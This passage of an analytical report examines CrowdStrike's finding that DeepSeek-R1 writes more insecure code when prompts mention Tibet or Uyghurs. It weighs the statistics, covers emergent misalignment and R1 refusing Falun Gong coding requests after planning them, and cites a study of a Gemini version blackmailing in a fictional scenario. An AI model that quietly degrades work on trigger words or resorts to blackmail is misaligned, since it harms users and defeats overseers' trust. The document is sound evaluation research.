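These results make it harder for a tester to infer a developer's aim. Suppose Ostrey's developer wanted to stop a rumor that the company's drivers stole parcels, and trained the model on many documents that repeated the rumor and labeled it false. The June version might then mention the thefts more often than before. This would count as a narrow patch because the training targeted Ostrey, but a tester who assumed the developer wanted to harm Ostrey would mistake its purpose for the opposite.

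### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

In November 2025, the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported that political words could make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. If training on political answers caused this, the training affected behavior far beyond those answers. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each tested with 121 versions of the system prompt. In one version, the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 attempted every task five times under each version, giving 250 answers per version and 30,250 in total.

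R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19 percent of the time with no added context and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt placed the control system in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43 percent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so DeepSeek's filters can't have caused the difference.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause but suggests the result may be a case of emergent misalignment. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values, and R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative. That association could have affected the code it wrote.

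The Tibet figure, taken alone, could be due to chance. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, two equal rates would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because both sides use the same 50 tasks. With 120 other versions compared with the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. A gap this size would need about 1,000 answers per version to have a good chance of passing Holm's correction.

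However, CrowdStrike reports significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and false alarms would be unlikely to cluster on these subjects. The full data could provide a much stronger test. The published list has 13 named organizations, 12 general contexts and nine options for a place or group, counting "none" in each case. Combining every general context with every place or group, and using the named organizations alone, gives exactly 121 versions, which suggests that Tibet appeared in 12 of them, with 3,000 answers in all. If those 12 differed by an average of 8.2 points from the same 12 contexts with no place or group, the gap would be more than seven standard errors, far too large for chance. But CrowdStrike gives a rate for only one Tibet version, and may well have picked a striking one for its blog post.

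The 19 percent baseline comes from prompts that mention neither Tibet nor an industrial control system, so the control system could account for some of the increase. A fairer comparison would use prompts that mention an industrial control system but no location, which CrowdStrike appears to have run.

Tibet is also an unusual setting for a programming task. R1's training data may include little code for projects there, and the unfamiliar setting might make its code worse. To check this, a tester could change the control system's location to Bhutan, which is similarly remote but less politically sensitive in China, and to Yunnan, a Chinese province that isn't the subject of a major political dispute. CrowdStrike's list has no such places, but it includes the Islamic State. If code for that group worsened by the same amount, R1 might be reacting to anything with a bad reputation, and a patch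 on Chinese politics wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

In a follow-up test, R1 repeatedly left severe security flaws in a website it built for Uyghurs, including an admin panel that anyone could open. Its websites for a football fan club had less serious flaws. This comparison is looser because CrowdStrike deliberately put several of the words that had caused problems into the Uyghur prompt. An equally detailed request for a website for another minority would be a better match.

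CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, and the size of the effect fits that view. By CrowdStrike's measure, nearly three-quarters of the answers for Tibet had no vulnerable code. A developer who wanted to sabotage Tibetan software could probably have done much more damage, although a small effect would be harder to notice.

R1's refusals are stronger evidence of political training than its insecure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then gave a short refusal. Chinese rules give developers a clear reason to train models to refuse such requests, but no obvious reason to train them to write insecure code when a request mentions Tibet. The insecure code could therefore be a side effect of training meant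 to shape R1's political answers. It could also come from negative associations in the initial training text, which would not require a patch.

Emergent misalignment is only a loose description of this result. In the insecure code experiment, the damage appeared on unrelated subjects without any special words, whereas R1 wrote good code by default and worse code when certain words appeared. If the behavior spread, it spread from political answers to programming, but only when the same political subjects came up. CrowdStrike's explanation, a negative association with those subjects, should affect other work about them too. A tester could check this by asking R1 for math lessons or travel plans that mention Tibet. If only the code gets worse, the explanation becomes less convincing.

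CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in one of the smaller R1 models, which is based on Meta's Llama. This isn't an independent replication, because the smaller model learned from R1's answers. If the original Llama doesn't write worse code for Tibet, the smaller model probably learned the effect from those answers.

Because R1's weights are public, other researchers can repeat the main test. To detect a change from 19 to 27.2 percent with 80 percent power, they would need about 410 independent answers on each side. They should also check the judge, a language model that correctly identified vulnerable code in 91 percent of 85 answers that a person also rated. Its 9 percent error rate is larger than the gap it measured, so they should hide the place names from it, as with the carriers' names.

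### Understanding and values

If the model hedges about Ostrey but not about Pellam, the tester can conclude that the training didn't change its answers about Pellam. It is much harder to conclude that the model doesn't understand why criticism should be balanced, because it might explain the principle well and still not apply it to Pellam. To test for understanding, the tester can ask it to judge two paragraphs about Pellam, one balanced and one not. If it prefers the balanced one and gives a good reason, it has some grasp of the principle, and the patch failed to connect that principle to what the model writes.

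A model's good explanation of a value doesn't show that the model holds it. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's principles, and the models then gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. They had learned facts about Claude's character that they didn't fully apply to themselves.

Different values can also produce the same good behavior on the trained topic. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, then trained them on identical examples. The models could generalize to different values from those examples, depending on the documents. Two models might therefore write the same balanced paragraph about Ostrey, one because it learned to be fair to companies and the other because it learned to avoid trouble. Asking them to criticize a company that can't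 sue anyone might reveal the difference, but more requests about Ostrey would not.

A specific behavior may not reflect anyone's values. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied odd habits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a fictional scenario. They traced both mainly to the teacher model, which wrote the answers used in fine-tuning. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the habit, but deleting the prompts from the training data did not. Ostrey's developer could similarly inherit a hedge from another company's model without choosing it or knowing which examples carried it.

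Judging the whole model by one patch would also be a mistake. The developer may have added the Ostrey sentence with a few hundred hastily written examples and taught honesty with millions of varied ones. The hedge could be a shallow rule even if the model's honesty carries over well to new situations. To find out whether it does, the tester would have to measure honesty with a separate set of prompts at several distances.
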